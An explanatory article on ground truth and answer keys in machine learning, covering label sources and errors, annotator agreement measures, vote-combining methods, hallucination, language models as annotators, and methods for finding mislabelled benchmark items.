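# Ground truth in machine learning: answer keys, label errors and hallucination

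## What is ground truth, and what does a language model have in its place?

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers that people treat as correct when they train or grade a model. For a program that sorts photographs of animals, the ground truth is a list that gives "cat" for one photograph and "dog" for the next. Each recorded answer is a label, and the labels of a test set together form its answer key. Despite its name, ground truth can contain errors, because a person or process produced every label. When a label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a mark.

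Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that isn't labeled true or false. They are also known to hallucinate, which means producing plausible statements that are false or that the source at hand does not support. Counting hallucinations requires an answer key, so wrong labels, an older problem in machine learning, can distort the count.

### From aerial surveys to datasets

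The modern term comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface with instruments on aircraft and satellites. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched scientific databases, newspapers and intelligence archives for its origin. A poem of 1833 uses the phrase to mean a fundamental truth, but the earliest uses Woodhouse found in the modern sense are in CIA documents on aerial reconnaissance from January and February 1964. One contains a request for full records of "the actual target conditions", including hourly weather reports and airport logs. A civilian use appeared in print in 1965. Woodhouse found no conclusive proof of the term's origin, but thinks it most likely came from military reconnaissance.

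A scanner on an aircraft records how much energy a field reflects at several wavelengths, but not which crop is growing there. Somebody has to visit the field, write down the crop and match the note to the image. *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* (Hoffer, 1971) describes how easily this matching goes wrong. Corn and soybeans look alike in scanner data for several weeks early in the season. In studies of water temperature, a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the overflight was critical. Hoffer also reported that the term "ground truth" had already fallen out of favour, partly because collection errors had sometimes made the data false, and proposed "surface observations" instead, but the new term did not catch on.

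By 1978, the same kind of field notes were being used to train computers. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information* (Joyce, 1978) gave instructions for a NASA land survey of Mississippi. Field workers marked out sites where they knew the land cover, ideally about 16 hectares each. A program used the satellite's measurements of those sites as a reference to assign a cover type to every other patch in the image. Joyce still put "train" and "recognize" in quotation marks. The labels already depended on convention as well as observation. Under one suggested rule, a wood counted as pine forest if pines made up at least 75 percent of the tree crown area.

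When the term spread to machine learning in general, it lost its connection to the physical ground. In *Ground truth to fake geographies*, Gil-Fournier and Parikka (2020) describe ground truth in machine learning as the set of given outcomes, "obtained by any means". Woodhouse suggests that what remote sensing really has is an "accepted reference value", a term from measurement standards. That term suits machine learning at least as well.

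### How a model learns from labels

Supervised learning is the standard way of turning labels into a working model. Developers collect examples, such as chest scans, and attach a label to each. They set some of the labelled examples aside as a test set and train on the rest. Training needs a loss, a formula that turns the disagreement between the model's outputs and the labels into a number. With n training examples, where xᵢ is the i-th example, yᵢ its label and f(xᵢ) the model's output, the total is

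L = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is small when output and label agree and large when they do not. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, little by little, to bring L down. Afterwards the developers run the model on the test set and count how often it matches the labels there.

That formula compares the model's outputs only with the labels, so training fits the model to the labels even when they are wrong. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "cat", L falls when the model outputs "cat". Likewise, a test accuracy of 95 percent means that the model agrees with 95 percent of the test labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

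A widely used mushroom dataset shows how much labels can differ from the facts they are meant to record. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) reports that the labels came from a field guide and that mushrooms of unknown edibility were put in the "poisonous" class. A model trained on the data therefore learns to separate edible mushrooms from those that are either poisonous or of unknown edibility, and no record survives of which were which. The same paper describes a classifier for the surface of Mars that reached 74 percent accuracy with 14 types of terrain. When the researchers regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader types and trained again, accuracy rose to 92 percent because the task had become easier, with no new information about Mars.

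Labels can also record more than the input contains. Hazy patches on a lung scan have many causes, and only other investigations can confirm a coronavirus infection. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2020) warns that if "COVID-19" was the most common label for such patches in the training data, the model may report the infection in patients who have something else. A test set from the same months, labelled in the same way, would do little to reveal the error. In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, Jaton (2017) followed a group of scientists developing an image-processing program and found that they used one reference database both to shape the program and to evaluate it. An error that appears in both parts of such a database does not lower the program's score.

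### Three sources of labels

How much to trust an answer key depends largely on where its labels came from. Most labels come from a measured outcome, a human judgement or a mechanical check, and each of these fails in different ways.

A biopsy result is a measured outcome. It still depends on a pathologist's interpretation, but the pathologist examines tissue from the suspected tumour rather than an image of the organ. Where such results exist, they are usually the best labels available. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* (2021) covered 186 studies of AI for cancer imaging and found that half used a definitive clinical standard, such as tissue results or patient follow-up.

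Measured outcomes are often missing, because doctors don't biopsy patients who seem healthy. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tool with hospital radiologists on prostate scans from 252 patients. Only 137 of them had a biopsy. Radiologists had judged the other 115 patients' scans unsuspicious, and the study assumed that these patients had no significant cancer. That is reasonable for most of them, since about 90 percent also had a low-risk blood measure. But those 115 make up two thirds of the 174 patients whom the answer key lists as free of significant cancer, and the radiologists' reading is correct by definition for all 115. If the AI tool had flagged a real tumour that the radiologists missed in one of these patients, the study would have counted it as a false alarm. The reported rates of correct all-clears, 73 percent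 for the radiologists and 67 percent for the tool, are therefore biased towards the radiologists, by an amount that nobody can know without the missing biopsies.

Researchers can avoid the gap by testing only on patients who had a biopsy. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* (2026) did so with 100 breast scans, each with a tissue result. But selecting patients this way produces an unusual sample. Sixty-one of the 100 cases were cancers, a far higher share than in any screening clinic, so we can learn little from the results about how the model would do on ordinary patients.

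When no measurement is available, people supply the labels, and a radiologist's reading of a scan becomes the correct answer. But experts make mistakes, and they disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent eleven months in a large American hospital while its managers evaluated five AI tools for reading scans. All five had high published accuracy against labels from qualified experts, but all five did poorly in the hospital's own trials. One tool "takes half the scalp with it" when outlining brain tumours, according to a dismayed manager.

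That failure was clear, but others were harder to interpret because the hospital's trials also relied mostly on expert opinion. For a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, the answer key was the average of two senior radiologists' readings. A tool can agree with one hospital's experts but not another's without anyone finding out which experts were right, and for bone age, little further testing could settle the question.

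Ground truth based on human judgement can also become circular. In a study of X-rays of cats and dogs, the correct answer for each finding was the median opinion of a panel that included the AI product under evaluation. The 2025 commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects that the product's own answers helped set the standard they were judged against.

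In a mechanical check, a computer decides whether an answer is correct. SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, gives a model a problem that users reported in real software, and the model writes a patch (a change to the code) to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests that the software's developers wrote. This is quick and avoids disagreement between annotators, but the result is only as reliable as the tests.

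Tests can be too weak to catch wrong patches. *UTBoost* (2025) added test cases to two versions of the benchmark, SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, and exposed 170 wrong patches in Lite and 92 in Verified that had passed the original tests. Other tests are too strict and reject correct patches, for instance by requiring a detail that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 27.6 percent of the benchmark's tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Tasks that models often fail are more likely to have faulty tests, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower. Still, the audit is evidence against the common view, stated in *SWE-ABS* (2026), that a correct patch must pass the tests although a wrong one may pass too.

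### What a language model learns from

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the loss is

−log p(the token that actually came next)

averaged over the text. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 after the first five words, the loss at that point is about 0.7. At a probability of 0.05 it is about 3, and training pushes the probability up. If another page has "Sydney" in the same place, the same formula pushes towards "Sydney".

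The text thus supplies its own labels, which record the token that came next. These labels are practically never wrong, and in that respect they are better than any that annotators produce, but they don't record whether a sentence is true. Training applies the same formula to a line from an encyclopaedia and a lie told by a character in a novel. Developers filter the text and favour some sources over others, which changes the mix, but the sentences are not marked as true or false. A pretrained model gets a great deal right because people write "Canberra" far more often than "Sydney" when naming Australia's capital. It can also produce false statements even when every sentence in its training text is correct.

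Jaton's essay *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, says that in training of this kind the output targets are used only to evaluate the model. That is true of targets that people annotate, but the next token is also a target, and nobody has to annotate it.

Human labels return in post-training, the later stages that turn a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers, on people's ratings of its answers, or on rewards from mechanical checks such as software tests. This training brings in all the weaknesses of those sources. A rating records which answer a rater preferred, and a rater may prefer a confident mistake. The choice of raters also matters. Högberg and colleagues cite GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whose developers used 40 contractors and warned that the group did not represent the people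 who would use the system.

Post-training also affects how a model handles uncertainty. Abstention means declining to answer, such as by saying "I don't know". Calibration here means that a model's stated probabilities match how often its claims are true, whereas in remote sensing it meant adjusting an instrument against known values. If a model is calibrated, 70 percent of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70 percent are true. Checking this also requires an answer key that establishes which claims are true.

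### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either a plausible statement that is false or a plausible statement that a given source does not support. The source may be a document that the user supplied or one that the model cites.

The two kinds of hallucination often occur together, but when the source is mistaken, one can occur without the other. Suppose a firm opened in 1978, but its annual report misprints the year as 1987. If a model summarises the report and gives 1987, the summary is faithful to the report but false about the firm. If it gives 1978, the date is true, but nothing in the report supports it. Grounding, the practice of tying a model's statements to a source that someone can check, directly addresses unsupported statements, but it helps with false ones only as far as the sources are right.

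Each sense therefore needs its own answer key, and the judge (the person or model that decides whether an answer passes) must use the right one. A judge using the annual report would pass the summary with 1987 and fail the one with 1978, while a judge using the firm's actual history would do the opposite.

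## How do people make an answer key, and what if they disagree?

The organisers of a labelling project first decide what the labels mean. If the task is to mark toxic comments, for example, they decide whether a sarcastic compliment counts. They write these decisions down as guidelines and test them in a pilot, a small batch that shows where annotators (the people or models that assign labels) apply them differently. After revising the guidelines, they have several annotators label each item independently. A vote or a senior reviewer then settles the disagreements, a step called adjudication. Finally, the organisers release the answer key, ideally with a record of how the labels were produced.

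### From guidelines to release

Writing the guidelines for a 2002 project on marking relations in text took more than a year, according to Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). One rule told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so for a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the US capital, they had to record that she was located there. A rule like this makes annotators agree, but Aroyo and Welty argue that it doesn't improve the labels, because people end up choosing answers they may not believe.

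To save time and money, projects often collect only one label each for more than 90 percent of their examples and have more than one person label the rest to measure agreement, according to Aroyo and Welty.

Projects that hire crowd workers online also have to catch the careless ones. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, describe an unusually strict system. In their main task, natural language inference, annotators read a short context and decide whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers wanted to record honest disagreement, so they couldn't treat disagreement as a sign of carelessness. Instead, they used as checks only examples on which more than 95 percent of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. A newcomer had to get five out of five right, then at least 75 percent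 of a training batch. After that, about one example in ten was a check, and the system blocked anyone who fell below 75 percent or missed four in a row. Nearly 40 percent of applicants failed the entry test, and the later checks removed about 14 percent. Even so, annotators typically spent only 10 to 13 seconds on each example.

Adjudication works best when the organisers fix the rule before they see the votes. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, revised the answer key of a test that asks which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. Three professional lexicographers independently reviewed each doubtful item, and any answer that two of them chose became the label. The researchers also removed items that had no good answer, and released each lexicographer's choices and reasons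 so that others can apply a different rule.

### How experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam

Crowd workers can judge whether one sentence follows from another, but few can answer a graduate chemistry question. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data-labelling company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions. The experts who wrote the questions also supplied the answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the process in detail in *Humanity's Last Exam*.

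Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions took part. Each submission had to include a question, a short answer or a set of options with the correct one marked, and a written solution. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone with an accepted question.

Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to answer each question before any reviewer looked at it. A question with an exact answer went to reviewers only if every model failed. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to succeed, since it might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for review.

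Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored questions in their own fields from 0 to 5 and suggested improvements. Each question received one to three reviews. The instructions required each question to have a single, objectively correct answer. Questions about morality and requests for a proof or an explanation scored zero, and legal questions had to include a date because the law changes. In a second round, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers from the first round picked the final set. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in Nature, reports 6,000 candidate questions, from which the organisers drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

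This process tested the questions' difficulty and clarity more thoroughly than the answers' correctness. A review took an estimated three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. For questions that took longer to check, the answer key therefore relied largely on the question writer's own answer.

The difficulty check also let wrong answers through more easily than right ones. As an invented example, suppose that 2 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that the models can solve 80 percent of the other 98. The check discards about 78 of the sound questions and keeps about 20. It also keeps both faulty ones, because a model's correct answer doesn't match the key and is counted as a failure. The share of wrong answers rises from 2 percent to about 9 percent. Any benchmark that selects questions because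 models "fail" them has this problem. The organisers estimated from their audits that experts dispute 15.4 percent of the public answers.

The selection also affects scores. GPT-4o got 2.7 percent on the finished test, but its wrong answers had helped determine which questions were included. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that such low scores are partly by design.

### Measuring agreement

The usual evidence that a set of labels is reliable is that annotators agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

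κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, check 100 comments for threats:

| | Ben: "no" | Ben: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "no" | 85 | 5 |
| Ana: "yes" | 5 | 5 |

Ana and Ben agree on 90 of the 100 comments, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each answers "no" 90 times and "yes" 10 times. If they had given those answers at random, both would have said "no" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "yes" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The 90 percent looks good mainly because threats are rare. Ana and Ben agree on 5 of the 15 comments that at least one of them flagged.

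If half the comments had been threats and the two annotators had again agreed on 90, split evenly between "yes" and "no", chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Kappa depends on how common each answer is as well as on how careful the annotators are, so comparing it between datasets is risky.

Similar measures exist for larger groups. Fleiss' kappa for the three lexicographers in the study by Philippov and colleagues was 0.537 on the hard items, although all three were professionals. Krippendorff's alpha can also account for how far apart two ratings are. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues used it in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), where three Icelandic specialists rated test questions as valid, flawed or severely flawed. On one machine-translated test, alpha was only 0.22, even though the specialists agreed that none of the sampled questions were valid and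 differed only on how bad they were. Kappa can also be misleadingly high, because annotators who have learned the same mistaken rule will agree with each other.

### Combining the votes

The simplest way to turn several labels into one is majority voting. If three annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With five annotators, this rises to 94.2 percent. Averaging numerical estimates can improve accuracy in the same way. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recalls a competition to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

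But a majority vote gives a careless annotator as much say as a careful one. If the organisers knew each person's accuracy, they could weight the votes. Measuring accuracy seems to require the true answers, which are exactly what is missing. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate both together. Their problem came from medicine, where several people may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. The method goes as follows:

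1. Guess the answers. For each item, take the share of votes for each answer as the probability that it is correct.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates. Treat the current probabilities as if they were right, and work out how often each annotator says B when the answer is A, says A when the answer is B, and so on. The resulting table is the annotator's confusion matrix. Also estimate how common each answer is overall.
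3. Re-weight the votes. For each item, recompute the probability of every possible answer from the error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For an item whose true answer might be k,

P(k | votes) ∝ πₖ × C₁(k, v₁) × C₂(k, v₂) × …

where πₖ is how common answer k is overall, vⱼ is the vote of annotator j, and Cⱼ(k, vⱼ) is the estimated probability that annotator j gives that vote when k is true. The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

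Suppose an item has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely before anyone votes. An annotator who is 90 percent accurate says A, and two who are 60 percent accurate say B. If A is correct, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is correct, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of A is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although a majority vote would have chosen B.

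The method keeps a full table of errors for each person, so it can also use answers that are consistently wrong. If someone always confuses two categories in the same way, their answers still provide information. The method ignores the votes of someone who answers "yes" to everything, because those votes provide none.

Organisers still use this method widely, including to combine experts' judgements. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI model labelled the organ shown on each tissue slide several times, and an adapted version of the method estimated the model's typical mistakes without seeing the correct answers. The researchers compared these estimates with the true mistakes and found that the method had identified the main ones, such as heart tissue labelled as muscle.

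The method's main assumption is that annotators make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. If two of three annotators copy from each other throughout a project, they always agree, so the method is likely to rate them as excellent and the honest third as unreliable. More rounds of re-weighting won't reveal the problem.

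The votes also don't determine which answer is which. If every A in the estimated truth became a B and vice versa, with the error tables switched to match, the estimate would fit the votes just as well. Starting from the majority vote normally prevents this swap, because it assumes most annotators are right more often than wrong. Starting from a set of known answers is safer. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models as annotators and started from 400 human labels. With only two annotators, the votes alone don't show which one is wrong when they differ.

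### Is there always one true label?

Majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method both assume that each item has one correct answer and that any other answer is an error. Since the 2010s, a growing number of researchers have disputed this. They see much of the disagreement among annotators as information about the item, and want datasets to keep the full distribution of answers.

Aroyo and Welty based their case on medical sentences, asking crowd workers which relation each sentence expressed between two marked terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, everyone chose "treats". The workers disagreed about another sentence, which reported that, with antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used in the Second World War against the insects that spread typhus. A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the claim is not explicit. The workers' disagreement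 was a good measure of how clear the sentence was, and a single label would not have recorded it.

Using experts did not settle such cases. The medical experts agreed on only 30 percent of the sentences, and their average accuracy was 79 percent, compared with 81 percent for the crowd. Their task was to judge whether the text supported a relation, but they tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence did not express them. For example, one sentence said only that a physician had identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease, and the experts labelled it as stating a cause.

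Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave plausible variation between annotators its current name, human label variation. It may come from an ambiguous item, an uncertain annotator, a real difference of opinion or several right answers. Plank separates it from error, such as a slip of attention. Plank also accepts that one true label makes sense for questions like "What is the capital of Italy?", but it often doesn't for questions like "Is this comment toxic?"

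The main argument for a single label is practical, because a test has to mark answers right or wrong. Philippov and colleagues say that an audited benchmark needs a single label that its makers can defend. Many disagreements are also simply mistakes. So the dispute is about how much of the disagreement in a real dataset would disappear with enough careful annotators.

Nie and colleagues built a dataset called ChaosNLI by gathering 100 new labels for each of 4,645 examples. About two thirds of the examples came from two well-known inference tests, and for these the researchers chose cases where only three of the five original annotators had backed the official answer. With 100 labels, the most popular answer changed in 25 percent of those chosen from one test and 32 percent of those from the other.

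Some of the original keys were wrong. One example pairs a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music. The original annotators voted three to two that the statement was definitely correct. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose "neither", since she might not be playing anything. Collecting more labels removed most of the disagreement here, as defenders of a single label would expect.

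In another example, a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between "definitely correct" and "neither". More votes will not produce a winner, and the official answer depends on who happened to be on the original panel. This is a general problem with small panels. If 60 percent of all possible annotators would choose one answer and 40 percent another, a random panel of five picks the less popular answer about 32 percent of the time.

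Other work also suggests that much of the disagreement will not go away. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found that disagreement over inferences persisted as they collected more ratings.

On ChaosNLI, the models of 2020 were nearly perfect when scored against a single label on examples where people agreed, but barely beat random guessing where people were most divided. Those models are outdated, but the scoring problem remains, because matching the label on a 50–50 example is weak evidence of a model's ability. If the answer key records how people's answers split, a scorer can compare that split with the model's own probabilities. One simple measure adds up the differences. If people split 50–50 and a model assigns 90 and 10 percent, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, while a perfect match scores 0.

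Keeping every label means keeping the mistakes too, so several researchers have tried to separate mistakes from real variation. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four annotators, because one dissenter among three may have clicked the wrong button. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use information about annotators' backgrounds to discard careless labels while keeping consistent differences between groups. Their method recovered the truth better than older ones on synthetic data, in which the researchers had planted the disagreements. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split disagreement into the difficulty of the item, each annotator's lasting tendencies and passing slips. For example, someone with medical training may consistently judge a claim about vitamin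 D differently from someone without it. A passing slip may occur when a tired annotator gives two different answers about whether Venus is closer to the sun than the earth is. Chew and colleagues also offer a statistical test of whether a task's labels fit one shared truth or a separate one for each annotator.

A single label is better when something other than opinion settles the answer, as with capital cities, sums and the weight of an ox, even if the annotators disagree. When three of five radiologists see a tumour on a scan, the patient either has one or doesn't, and the split is a reason to do a biopsy. The full distribution suits tasks that ask how people read or react to something, such as whether a comment is offensive or which emotion it expresses. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, go further and call the whole ground-truth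 paradigm a fallacy that treats disagreement as technical noise. This fairly describes many projects on offensive language, but it is too sweeping for questions of fact. In either case, releasing the individual labels takes little effort and lets later users decide for themselves.

### Language models as annotators

Since people are slow and expensive, language models now do much of this work. On some tasks they are about as good as experts. Against the corrected word-sense key, Philippov and colleagues found that the best model scored 95.6 percent when choosing from a list of dictionary senses. On the hard items, a top model agreed with the lexicographers about as well as they agreed with one another when the senses were broad. It did significantly worse with the original dictionary's fine distinctions, although the lexicographers often disagreed on those too.

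The same study used models to relabel an older, human-labelled training collection. Three existing programs, retrained on the new labels with no other change, improved by several points on tests that had not been relabelled. For this task, then, the models' labels were more useful for training than the old human ones.

Results are much worse where models are weak and nobody checks the output. Ingimundarson and colleagues examined samples from twelve Icelandic test sets. In one, which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated from Wikipedia, fewer than half of the sampled items were valid. One item, based on an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, asked for the parents of a "Sigurjón Nordal". The article mentions no such person, so the question rests on a hallucination, yet the key gives Salvör's own parents as the answer. A similar set of questions and answers, which GPT-4o wrote and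 people then verified and corrected, was much better.

An answer key written by a model is biased, even if the model is accurate, because it gives higher scores to models that make the same mistakes. Suppose a model with 90 percent accuracy writes the key for a yes-or-no test. A closely related model that gives identical answers scores 100 percent. An unrelated model, also 90 percent accurate but with independent errors, matches the key when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so it scores 82 percent. A perfect model scores 90 percent, less than the related model. The errors of real models fall somewhere between identical and independent, since the models learn from overlapping text and share some of their mistakes.

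Philippov and colleagues trained a small model on their relabelled collection. It scored 87.4 percent on the earlier version of the word-sense test and 90.5 percent on their own corrected version. They describe the higher score as only confirmatory, because one model helped both to produce the training labels and to correct the key. The corrected key is probably more accurate, which would raise any good model's score, but the score alone can't show how much of the gain comes from the more accurate key and how much from using the same model for both tasks.

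A common compromise is to let models draft the key and have people approve it. In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), human reviewers verified the reference answer to every generated question with help from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and made the final decision. This catches errors that the reviewers can recognise, but it is less reliable on questions too hard for them, where they may accept what the model suggests.

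Using several models instead of one helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If the models share a mistake, the Dawid-Skene method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy, just as it does with people who copy from each other. A few hundred labels from people who have not seen the models' answers can reveal such a mistake.

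## How can wrong labels be found and corrected?

Rechecking every label in a large dataset takes about as much work as labelling it the first time, and most of that work is spent on labels that are already correct. Correction projects therefore tend to use models to flag suspicious labels and people to check them. The usual sign of a wrong label is that a model confidently predicts a different one. But models also make confident mistakes, so it is hard to tell whether the label or the prediction is wrong.

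### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out a widely used method. It needs only the labels and a model's predicted probabilities, and any model that produces probabilities will do. It works as follows:

1. Predict each item with a model that did not train on it. Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, then repeat until every item has a prediction. A model that had trained on an item might simply have learned its label, right or wrong.
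2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" that the model gives to the items labelled "dog".
3. Assign each item to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable. If none does, leave the item out.
4. Flag the items whose assigned class differs from their label.

Suppose a dataset has eight photographs:

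| Photo | Label | Probability of dog | Probability of fox | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | dog |
| 2 | dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | dog |
| 3 | dog | 0.85 | 0.15 | dog |
| 4 | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | fox |
| 5 | fox | 0.10 | 0.90 | fox |
| 6 | fox | 0.20 | 0.80 | fox |
| 7 | fox | 0.55 | 0.45 | none |
| 8 | fox | 0.75 | 0.25 | dog |

The threshold for "dog" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.70, and the threshold for "fox" is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.60. The method flags photos 4 and 8. The model also gives "dog" the higher probability for photo 7, but 0.55 is below the 0.70 threshold, so the method doesn't flag it.

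The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong:

| | Assigned to dog | Assigned to fox |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dog | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled fox | 1 | 2 |

The second row covers only three of the four photos labelled "fox", so the method scales it up by 4/3. The method then estimates 1 + 1.33 = 2.33 wrong labels out of 8, or 29 percent. Eight photos are too few for a useful estimate, but the same arithmetic applies to a million.

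Each class has its own threshold because models are often more confident about some classes than others. If a model gives high "dog" probabilities to everything, the threshold for "dog" rises too.

Northcutt and colleagues designed the method to remove suspicious items before training. To correct an answer key, people need to check the flagged items, because a flagged label isn't always wrong. The MIT lecture notes *Label Errors and Confident Learning* sort the flags on the photo dataset ImageNet into three groups: wrong labels, images that show several objects, and classes that overlap, such as "bathtub" and "tub". ImageNet also has two classes called "maillot", which relabelling can't fix.

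The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true class. Foxes may be mislabeled more often than cows, but a blurred photo of a fox is assumed to be no more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Under this assumption, Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds every wrong label and flags no correct ones if two conditions hold. Real foxes must be more likely than any other animal to get the label "fox", and the errors in the model's probabilities must stay within certain limits.

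Real datasets satisfy these conditions only roughly, and the model learns from the same labels it is supposed to check. It can spot a label that conflicts with the rest, but it will miss a mistake that annotators made consistently. A model trained on the mushroom dataset, where unknown species are labeled "poisonous", would learn to label them the same way and would not flag those labels as errors.

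### Using the answers of many models

Many benchmarks for language models are too small to train a model on, but dozens of models have already answered their questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used such answers to look for wrong labels. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to their ability and the question's difficulty. Land and Bikel treated 114 language models as the test-takers and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks as the test. Some of the questions have factual answers, and others ask which of several responses is best.

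For each question, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Very weak models match the key with probability c, often by guessing, and very strong models match it with probability d.

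If the key is right, d should be close to 1 even for a hard question, because a strong enough model will answer it correctly. If the key is wrong, better models are less likely to give the listed answer, and d falls towards 0. The audit therefore fitted two curves to each question, one with d = 1 and one with d = 0, and flagged the question if the curve with d = 0 fitted the answers better.

For example, a question with two options might have c = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 0. A weak model has ability −1 and a strong one has ability 1. With d = 1, the weak model matches the key 56 percent of the time and the strong one 94 percent. With d = 0, these figures are 44 and 6 percent. The probability that the weak model matches the key and the strong one doesn't is 0.56 × 0.06 = 0.03 with d = 1 and 0.44 × 0.94 = 0.41 with d = 0, so this result is strong evidence of a wrong label.

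Of the 874 questions the audit flagged, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged ones. Excluding subjective questions, 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten best models' answers differed from the answer key, reached 91.5 percent.

These percentages depend on another model, GPT-5.4, which judged which labels were wrong after reading arguments from models on both sides. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models tested, although leaving it out barely changed the ranking. Land and Bikel reviewed the most strongly flagged questions by hand and found that GPT-5.4 had caught many real errors but sometimes upheld a label that was a matter of taste.

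They traced the errors to three causes:

- **Mechanical rules.** This was the most common cause. The hard part of one benchmark, RM-Bench, pairs a good response, cut to its bare minimum, with a detailed response that contains a planted flaw. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response marked as better is a single sentence restating the request, and the one marked as worse is a working program.
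- **Inherited errors.** One question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key says 150, an error copied from an older benchmark, and the correct answer of 240 isn't among the options.
- **No single best answer.** In one mathematics question, two of the options differ only by a space.

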